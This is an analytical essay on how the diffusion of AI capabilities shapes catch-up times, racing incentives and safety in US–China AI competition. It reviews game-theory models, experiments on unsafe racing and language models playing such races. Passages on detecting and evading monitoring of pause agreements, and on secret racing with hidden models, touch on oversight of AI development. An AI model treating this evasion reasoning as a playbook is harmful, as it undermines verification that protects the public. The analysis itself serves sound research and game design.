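The correct rule for this case is still short enough to print on a card. Each turn, the umpire multiplies the gap by 0.67, then adds 2.47 times the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research. When the leader halts, that difference is −0.2, so the second step subtracts about half a point. When the leader runs at full speed, the difference is 0.8 and the gap stays at 6. Players can choose any speed in between, and the same rule covers slowing, pausing and restarting.

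### Where Gan's numbers come from

In Gan's full model, unlike this simple version, own research speeds up. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. More capable models also help with research, and at the top of the scale the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the bottom. Gan fits the follower's own research and its rate of diffusion to two targets, the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time. The fitted follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month and starts with the 81 percent diffusion share given earlier.

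Both targets are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and *How to pace the US frontier* doesn't derive either from data. For the lag, Gan uses the middle of the group's four-to-eight-month range.

The result depends heavily on that choice. In the constant-speed version, with the catch-up time held at twelve months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. With a six-month lead, shortening the catch-up time to nine months also lowers the share to 58 percent. The group's estimate of "approximately a year" could easily cover nine months, so the 81 percent is best read as one point in a wide range.

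The calibrated follower looks too weak in a rough check against compute spending. Its own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenth of the leader's compute would still be about six times the calibrated follower's 1.7 percent. In Gan's model, a follower with that tenth would research at about a third of the leader's pace at equal capability. His results for followers of similar strength give catch-up times of 7.6 to 9.1 months.

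The conflict is greater within the AI Futures Project's own work. *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will gather about 10 percent of the world's advanced compute in one project, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute could keep pace from six months behind without any diffusion, and would catch up in six months. The calibration might still be right if Chinese laboratories use their compute much less productively, or if pace depends on compute more steeply than its square root, but nothing in the two judgments shows that either is true. For a game about China and the United States, eight or nine months seems at least as defensible as twelve.

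### What a leader can do with the time

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by reducing either diffusion or the follower's own research. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These reductions differ in size and difficulty, and Gan doesn't model their cost, so the results can't be used to rank security against export controls. The simple formula gives a cleaner comparison for small changes. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months.

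The leader could also keep a small research programme going instead of stopping. It normally puts half its compute into capability research, but Gan finds that about 0.86 percent is enough to keep it ahead indefinitely. At 0.5 percent, with more compute going to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because the calibrated follower is so weak. Against a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the same formula gives a minimum of 5 percent. A leader at the minimum has almost no catch-up time left, so it can't respond if the follower suddenly does better than expected.

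If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time a follower that secretly resumes research would need to catch the paused leader. Gan calculates a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of a mutual pause, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. If the follower's own research doubles each year, the simple formula gives similar times of 12.1, 8.2 and 5.2 months in the 80 percent case. A game can include this effect by doubling one number on the follower's card for every year of the pause, while leaving the players' capability scores unchanged.

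Gan uses the shrinking time to estimate how long an agreement could last. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32 percent. Fairly light monitoring achieves that when there are twelve months to catch a cheat, but the countries need about twice as much when there are fewer than six. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, it lasts until month 25.5.

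These dates depend on illustrative payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, and on the assumption that catching up with a frozen leader counts as a victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts after the planned 36 months and still reaches the end of the scale first, at month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to make threats or damage the other programme. Games often leave unclear whether it can. If the rules award victory only to the first player to reach superintelligence, a temporary lead is worth little, and players have less reason to cheat.

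One of Gan's results goes against the proposals he took his numbers from. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in development, when AI is dangerous but also useful for safety work. It favours a ceiling on each company's assessed risk, which would slow companies most at that stage. It also suggests allowing AI research only with models that are at least several months old, perhaps nine. When Gan models the leader alone, the ceiling reduces its catastrophe risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the age requirement reduces it to 68 percent. With a racing follower, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent and the age requirement raises it to 87 percent, because the follower catches up while both are highly capable. A steady limit that allots 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

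The increase in risk depends on when the danger ends. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's programme, so any delay to the leader prolongs the follower's dangerous period. If each programme instead remains dangerous until it finishes, the risk is 99 percent with the race, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the restriction to older models. The two measures then no longer add risk, but the other options also lose most of their benefit. The AI Futures Project chose the 75 percent starting point only as an example. The mechanism still seems safe to use in a game: slowing late can leave two dangerous programmes running side by side. How a racing follower changes the incentive to cut safety belongs with the models of racing.

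### Where the equation may fail

Proportional leakage is plausible when the gap is small. A follower can learn little from a model barely better than its own, and a laboratory just behind the leader has few proven results left to copy. Proportional leakage is less plausible when the leader can decide what others see. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Distillation would then depend on the follower's distance from the best model it can use, rather than from the best model in existence.

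Suppose that, in the 80 percent case, the leader keeps its internal model 3 points ahead of its public one, and that all diffusion comes from the public model. At full speed, the gap between the follower and the internal model settles at 9 points instead of 6. If the leader then halts, the follower takes 12.1 months to reach the public model and another 15 months to cover the last 3 points alone, at 0.2 points a month. Keeping a model private therefore more than doubles the catch-up time. This probably overstates the effect, since some internal progress would still spread through staff and algorithms. But a game with private models needs to specify whether diffusion through each route depends on the gap to the public model or to the internal one.

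The equation also sets no limit on how much a follower can absorb, so if the gap doubles, the follower learns twice as fast. Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt this. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it. Followers also have to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be strange if copying could replace the experiments.

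The size of the follower's model matters too. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Both learned from the same model, so the difference between them came from their own capacity. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage.

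A cap on diffusion can keep the gap from ever reaching a resting level. If the follower in the 80 percent case can absorb at most 0.5 points a month, it advances by 0.7 while the leader advances by 1, so the gap widens by 0.3 points every month. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* limits diffusion more gently, multiplying its rate by a term for trade openness, foreign investment or the country's capacity to absorb technology. In a game, that multiplier could rise when a follower buys chips or recruits experienced staff. Compute would then speed up both the follower's own research and its learning from others.

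The assumption of a single scale is the easiest to test, and it fits the evidence poorly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an independent blog analysis, compares Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, with American models on several measures. Kimi K3 was one to two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to short coding and agent tasks. A preliminary score put it about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. It scored below a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but led every American model on a test of web page design.

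An average of those gaps would work for a game about general economic strength, but it would mislead players in a game where one skill decides the outcome, such as automating AI research or breaking into computer systems. The designer could run the same equation on two or three separate tracks, each with its own gap and rate of diffusion. A follower could then lead on one track, and diffusion there would run from the follower to the leader. Epoch AI points out that the richest laboratories also copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish open models. Gan's single scale can't represent this, because a follower that is behind on it has nothing the leader lacks.

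## What models of racing say about fast and slow diffusion

The catch-up formula treats each player's speed as fixed, but players in a game choose how fast to go. Diffusion gives them a reason to race because it keeps rivals close together, so a little extra effort can decide who comes first (the closeness effect). It also gives them a reason to slow down, because it shortens the time the winner has the technology to itself (the prize effect). If being ahead is worth a fixed amount each month, winning is worth a third as much when the follower arrives after 4 months instead of 12.

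A designer therefore can't tell from the rate of diffusion alone whether players should race harder. Economists and game theorists have studied both effects, but mostly in separate models, few of which include diffusion.

### Patent races and trailing firms

In a patent race, firms pay for research, and the first to succeed gets the exclusive right to sell the invention. Jennifer Reinganum argued in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that a challenger can have more reason to invest than the leader. Suppose the leader earns 10 a month from its current product, and a new product would earn its inventor 12 a month and make the old one worthless. Inventing it a month sooner would gain the leader only 2, because it would have earned 10 that month anyway, but would gain the challenger, which has no earnings to lose, the full 12. Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk drive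 makers found that trailing firms innovated more than the leader.

Firms that are far behind may stop paying for research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point to a group of models from the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress and laggards become discouraged because they expect to lose. Diffusion can keep a laggard close enough to the leader to think it worth continuing, so a game's catch-up rule also affects how many players stay in the race.

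*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms compete away each other's profits, so each gains a lot by getting a step ahead. A firm that is a step behind can only draw level, where profits are low, so fierce competition discourages it from doing research. The follower can also copy the leader's technology at a fixed rate without doing any research. If the leader moves further ahead, the follower automatically moves up too, so the leader has no reason to do more research.

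An earlier paper by Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) used the same step-by-step approach and varied how easy copying was. A little imitation nearly always made the economy grow faster because firms were level more often, but a lot of it slowed growth because a lead was no longer worth paying for. This is the closest the older literature comes to weighing the closeness and prize effects against each other. However, these economists counted faster innovation as a gain and included no disaster in their models.

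### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds the risk of disaster. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus enmity, the paper's measure of how much a team minds losing.

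When teams know each other's capabilities, a short calculation gives the leader's safety. Call the lead in capability Δ, enmity e and the leader's safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means:

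s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

Both effects of diffusion appear in this fraction. If followers keep up more easily, Δ shrinks and the leader becomes less safe. If losing also matters less because the loser will soon have the same technology, e shrinks and the leader becomes safer. If the lead falls to 0.1 and enmity falls to a third, safety stays at 0.3, but if only the lead falls, safety drops to 0.1. The paper has no equation linking Δ to e, and many arguments about diffusion amount to disagreements over which of the two diffusion changes more.

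More teams also make this race more dangerous, because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), all players start level and differ only in speed. They need a set number of rounds to reach AI supremacy. Safe players pay a cost each round. Unsafe players skip it and move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may lose everything they have earned in a setback. Successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of simulated players.

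When the final prize is far larger than the income from each round, players who all play unsafe share the prize 1.5 times as quickly as players who all play safe. This makes them better off on average if the risk of a setback is below 33 percent. But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the population ends up playing unsafe even though everyone would be better off if they all played safe.

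Neither threshold includes the size of the prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs of the same game. With its standard figures, the final prize is worth 100 a round and ordinary sales bring in 4. Cutting the prize to a third lowers the upper threshold only from about 77 to 75 percent, because 33 is still much more than 4. Even cutting it to one twenty-fifth leaves the threshold a little below 60 percent. The prize effect can therefore be real but too weak to change what players do. Unsafe play loses more of its advantage when supremacy is so remote that ordinary sales matter more than the prize.

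Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied who competes with whom. Placing players on a grid, where each faces the same number of rivals, made almost no difference to how often they played unsafely. When a few players faced many rivals and most faced only a few, unsafe play fell in nearly every setting. A game in which four teams all compete with one another is closer to the grid, where unsafe play was more common, because every team has the same number of rivals.

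### A worked contest

In these races the higher score or the faster player wins for certain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make winning a matter of chance, which suits a game with dice. Two states each choose to race or pause, and the chance of winning is a logistic function of the lead. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability:

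P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a given lead raises the odds of winning. A player that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B, added to Δ/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, or about 2.7 when B is 1. The table illustrates this with B = 1 and a clear leader who is 2σ ahead.

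| Player | Both make the same choice | Player races, rival pauses | Player pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 88% | 95% | 73% |
| Equal | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Trailing player | 12% | 27% | 5% |

Racing raises a player's chance of winning by 23 percentage points when it is level with its rival, but by only 7 when it is clearly ahead. This difference is the closeness effect. A trailing player gains 15 points by racing, which more than doubles its chance.

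B is the safety that a racing state gives up, divided by σ. Based on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so B is 1 when σ is 0.15. Their charts set σ to 0.1 or 0.2, which makes B 1.5 or 0.75.

Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on how much winning matters and how bad losing control would be. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control is measured against a safe win, so a cost of 2 means it is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Each player has a threshold above which it pauses even if the rival is racing. For B = 1, the thresholds are:

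| Player | Winner takes all (W = 1) | Prize cut to a third (W = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.2 | Pauses at any cost |
| Equal | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Trailing player | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Suppose the harm from losing control is 2. If the winner takes all, the clear leader pauses, but the trailing player races anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. If the prize falls to a third of its original value, the trailing player's threshold for pausing drops below 2, so both players pause.

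Diffusion may also bring the trailing player level with the leader. In this model, the former leader's threshold then rises from 0.2 to 3.9 if winning still brings everything, but only to 0.6 if the prize falls to a third. The prize would have to fall to about 24 percent, or from 12 months of exclusive use to less than three, for the former leader's incentive to race not to rise at all. The trailing player's threshold and incentive to race fall in both cases, because drawing level gives it more to lose from a disaster.

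Laggards give up in patent races but gamble in this contest because they have different things to lose. A laggard in a patent race pays for its own research and probably gets nothing back. In this contest, the downside of racing is a catastrophe that happens only if the racing player wins, so a player that will probably lose risks little by gambling. Real laboratories face both the expense and the risk of catastrophe. A game in which racing uses none of the follower's money or chips will make the follower more reckless than a patent race model would suggest.

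The lead never changes in this contest. Each state chooses once, and the race ends when one finishes. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason for some caution about the choice of 15 percent and the judgment that a moratorium is becoming more plausible.

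### What rivals know and when they learn it

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that an AI race becomes more dangerous, on average, as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely behind also knows it can get ahead by giving up a little safety. But a leader that knows its rival is far behind can maintain full safety without losing its lead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how states invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite it and *Racing to the Precipice* for two patterns that also appear in their own contest: nearly equal rivals are most likely to race, and pausing becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks.

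Information can also make restraint possible. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance at the same speed until one stops for good, and disaster becomes more likely as the leader advances. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But when trust is only moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

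These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, then choose once, so they can't respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies learn how a rival is behaving in time to respond. In Intelligence Rising, all teams commit in secret and each turn represents two years, so a team that breaks a promise to slow down can gain two years of progress before anyone reacts, even if the facilitator then reveals everything.

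In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and restart. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing at full speed, and disaster is possible whenever the leading company's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The companies race when the risk is low, but both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do.

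In one example, the leader's capability is 0.20 and the follower's is 0.10. If the follower will slow down once it has caught up, the leader holds back and lets it catch up, after which both move at the speed of safety research. If the follower will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of only about 1.5 percent. In this example, a close rival isn't dangerous in itself, because both can hold back once they are level.

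Private models make this arrangement harder to maintain. If a new model stays hidden until its release, a company can race unseen during the delay. Its lead then equals the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the speed at which safety advances. With a six-month delay and safety advancing at half speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The lead lasts because the rival can respond only by racing at the same speed.

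The model has no diffusion, and adding some would help the companies cooperate. With the values from the example and a constant risk of the same effective size, a company gains by racing in secret once the release delay exceeds 0.61 of the model's time units. If the rival could instead catch up by copying as soon as its response reached the market, a company would gain by racing forever only if the delay exceeded about 1.06. Fudenberg and Koh suggest another remedy, shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators track the progress of internal models.

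### When players can choose to share

In the models so far, diffusion has been either absent or outside the players' control. In *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), each team chooses whether to publish its model or keep it closed. Publishing brings the team some progress from outside contributors and a better reputation, but also gives each rival a separate amount of progress. Each team cares only about the gap between itself and its best rival, so it should publish when it would gain more than that rival.

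Suppose three teams have scores of 10, 8 and 4. If the first team publishes, it gains 1 and the second gains 2, so its lead would shrink from 2 to 1 and it chooses not to publish. If the third team publishes, it gains 1 and the leader gains only 0.3, because the third team's model is weaker. This cuts the third team's deficit from 6 to 5.3, so it publishes. Mladenovic and colleagues expect trailing teams to publish often for this reason, since leaders learn little from them. A leader may also publish if most of the benefit goes to teams too far behind to threaten it.

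*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. A larger quality lead over open models favours staying closed, and may even give the leading company a reason to hold back the open ecosystem. A game that makes publication always generous or always a mistake leaves out how much the choice depends on a player's position.

Mladenovic and colleagues account for the closeness effect of publishing but not the prize effect, because in their model the reward for being ahead doesn't fall when rivals can copy more. A LessWrong post, *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, covers the prize effect. In the post's model, a company can charge customers only for the extra value of its closed model over the best free one. Suppose an open model is worth 10 a month to a customer, the company's current model 14 and a possible upgrade 18. The upgrade brings in an extra 4 a month,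 or 48 over 12 months. If an open model worth 16 will appear after four months, the upgrade brings in an extra 4 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, or 32 in total. If the new open model will match the upgrade, the upgrade brings in nothing extra after the fourth month, and the total falls to 16, a third of the original amount.

In this model of racing, open releases discourage racing only when they threaten to overtake what the company already sells. An open model that stays below the company's current one reduces revenue by the same amount whether or not the company upgrades, so the company still has the same reason to upgrade.

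One commenter under the post argued that governments would respond differently from companies. China might put its resources elsewhere if it thought it was too far behind, but spend much more on AI once an open model had brought its researchers near the frontier. Someone replied that the same could be true of a company that is behind. The commenter answered that open models also make a company's closed model less profitable, which matters much less to a government. A government may care more about being the first to gain a decisive lead. Under those assumptions, an open release keeps the follower in the race without greatly reducing the value of winning.

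*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the extreme case of fast diffusion, in which everyone publishes instantly. In the model, no laboratory can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together.

### Which models contain diffusion

Another kind of model treats the follower's arrival as a random event. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) gives each group a certain chance per year of obtaining a substitute for a restricted model, whether by theft, distillation, a foreign release or its own work. The rates for independent routes add up. If theft alone would take 12 months on average, and the group's own research alone would also take 12, the two together would take an average of six. Nobody in the model chooses whether to race, but an umpire could use its arrival rule in a game by rolling for each route.

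| Model | What separates the players | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reinganum | One firm already has a product | None |
| Aghion and colleagues | At most one step | The follower copies at a fixed rate |
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Capability set before play | None |
| Han and colleagues | Speed gained by skipping safety | None |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities that rivals may not know | None |
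| Roussel and colleagues | A fixed lead | None, though spillovers can reduce the winner's advantage |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | Time at different speeds | None; the gap closes only if the leader slows or stops |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Starting position and own progress | Only through voluntary release |
| Commey | Who obtains a substitute first | A rate for each group, but no choice to race |

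Most of these models therefore show what happens when rivals are close, but not what happens when diffusion has brought them close. Diffusion also shrinks the prize for winning, whereas a small fixed lead leaves it intact. Applying the Preemption result, that near-equals race, directly to a world of fast copying ignores this reduction in the prize.

### Whether the winner can make its lead last

The balance between the two effects depends on whether the winner can secure a lasting advantage before the follower catches up. The winner might do this by disabling a rival's programme, gaining permanent control of a market, or using AI to speed up research until nobody can catch up. Suppose being ahead is worth 1 a month until the follower catches up, and a lasting advantage is worth another 100. The table shows how the value of winning changes with the time the follower takes to catch up.

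| Time needed to make the lead permanent | Follower arrives after 12 months | After 4 months | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 112 | 104 | 2 |
| 6 months | 112 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 months | 12 | 4 | 2 |

If the winner needs 18 months to make its lead permanent, nobody can do so in any of these cases, and faster diffusion only makes a modest prize smaller. If it needs 6 months, cutting the follower's delay from 12 months to 4 removes nearly all of the reason to race. But if it needs only 3, the same cut reduces the prize by just 7 percent and brings the rivals much closer together, which makes the race more dangerous than it was with slow diffusion.

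In Commey's model, the follower catches up at a random time, which smooths out these sudden drops. If the winner needs three months to finish, its chance of doing so before the follower catches up is 78 percent when the follower takes 12 months on average, 47 percent when it takes four and 22 percent when it takes two. Moderately fast diffusion can then be the worst case, because rivals are close enough to overtake each other and whoever wins still has a fair chance of staying ahead.

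## How people play when they are ahead or behind

In theory, a player who falls behind may give up or gamble, depending on what racing costs. Experiments with paid participants show what people actually do, at least in short games for small sums.

### An AI race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the experiment closest to an AI strategy game. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran it online. Two strangers play rival companies, and in each round they choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more right away, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race averages nine rounds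 and neither player knows when it will end.

Whoever has taken more steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner may then lose everything they earned in the race to a setback. The risk is the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent risk. Tied players face the same kind of risk, but a loser faces none and keeps their earnings from each round.

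A high cap can make second place attractive. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other opens with Safe and then plays Unsafe, staying half a step behind. Over nine rounds, the follower earns 16.6 units. The winner averages 47.4 units with a 60 percent cap but only 11.8 with a 90 percent cap. Fernández Domingos and Han find the same incentive in a computer model of the game. At the highest cap, the only stable strategy among the four they consider is to open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

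The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play Safe more often with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time with either cap. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict Unsafe play. To measure it, they had asked everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the choice did not significantly predict how people played the race.

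The researchers added the version with a 10 percent cap after seeing that their original model had not predicted how people behaved. Unsafe play rose to 64 percent, a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison. But each version ran on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the players with the 10 percent cap, compared with 23 percent with the 60 percent cap. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and allows for partners influencing each other.

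### Copying a rival and trying to catch up

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, using analyses they had not registered in advance. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, if a player had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

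The effect of race position is harder to isolate because Unsafe moves put players ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. In a simple comparison, the reckless play that put people ahead could therefore look like a result of being ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han let the effect of position vary with what both players did in the previous round. Adding their coefficients gives the following estimates.

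| Previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who fall behind therefore play Unsafe more often mainly when both players have just played Safe. Even then, the result is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes the player's opening move, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it. In a regression where the effect of position can't vary with the previous moves, players who are ahead play Unsafe slightly more often. The last two rows may simply reflect habitual Unsafe players, who tend to get ahead by playing that way.

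The type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play, gives weaker results for both patterns. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls from 0.61 to 0.28, and neither that effect nor the effect of position quite reaches significance. This doesn't rule out copying, because two strangers could have arrived at a similar level by copying each other earlier in the race. But the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers caution against treating the link between one round's move and the next as causal.

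### When speed costs money

In patent-race experiments, players pay for speed instead of accepting a risk. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races to 16 points for a prize of 20 units. In each round, a player could buy no points, one for 0.2 units or two for 0.8. Some races started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points.

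Players invested most when they were level, at about 1.7 points a round. Leaders invested about 1.5 and followers 0.8 to 1.0. Players who began with a head start won about 95 percent of the time. Theory predicts that a follower at least two points behind will stop investing, but people did not give up as fully as that, though the followers' average includes players only one point behind, who sometimes have good reason to continue.

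Earlier experiments showed less clearly that leaders try harder than followers. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, and that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as theory predicted. Luck may explain the difference, because progress was uncertain in Zizzo's races, whereas every purchase in Kassab and Xie's produced a known number of points. A follower who might get lucky has more reason to continue, so followers may keep trying for longer in an AI game with dice than in one without.

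Longer contests with several prizes also tended to produce lasting leaders. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, found this in most versions of their experiment, although theory predicted that small rule changes would often keep rivals competing. The working paper version also reports that investment was highest when rivals were close. An experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), summarised by Kassab and Xie, varied how strongly firms competed for customers. Stronger competition raised research spending by firms that were level and lowered it among those that were behind.

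Losing players tend to behave differently when a contest lets them choose how much risk to take. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several studies of such contests, including work by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), and report that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the effect varies with the rules, relative standing, gender and earlier results. Together with the patent races, these contests fit the theory that followers cut back when catching up is expensive and gamble when it is only risky. But none of these experiments tested the same people in both situations, so other differences between the games could explain part of the contrast.

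### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

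Players with similar averages can still play differently. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time with the 10 percent cap and almost never with the highest cap, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. The researchers also sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used every pattern, while almost all of the two Claude models' races fell into two.

Two OpenAI models also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which resembles the falling-behind effect. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because frequent Unsafe play put companies in the lead, which also made the comparison between human winners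 and losers misleading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position.

The description of the executive affected play far more than position in the race did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A designer who uses language models as players in an AI strategy game could therefore make them more or less reckless through the wording of the prompt, then mistakenly attribute that recklessness to the catch-up rule.

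It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison, which were not tested this way, may do much better.

### What a catch-up rule could do to players

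A rule that keeps a trailing team visibly behind may lead the team to play recklessly or to cut back, depending on what it gives up by moving faster. A facilitator who sees a trailing team take wild risks should check what the team gives up by taking them before concluding that trailing teams are naturally reckless.

Keeping players level doesn't necessarily make them less aggressive. In Kassab and Xie's patent races, players invested most when they were level. In the AI race, a rival's last move predicted a player's next choice better than race position did, so in a close game, one team's decision to cut safety could spread to the others. Restraint can spread the same way, since two players who copy each other and both open with Safe will stay Safe.

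Copying also depends on what players can see. Participants in the AI race saw their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress after every round. Teams in Intelligence Rising can research in secret, so other teams may respond to suspicions about their rivals. A catch-up rule could therefore produce different behaviour in the two games even if it closed the gap at the same rate.

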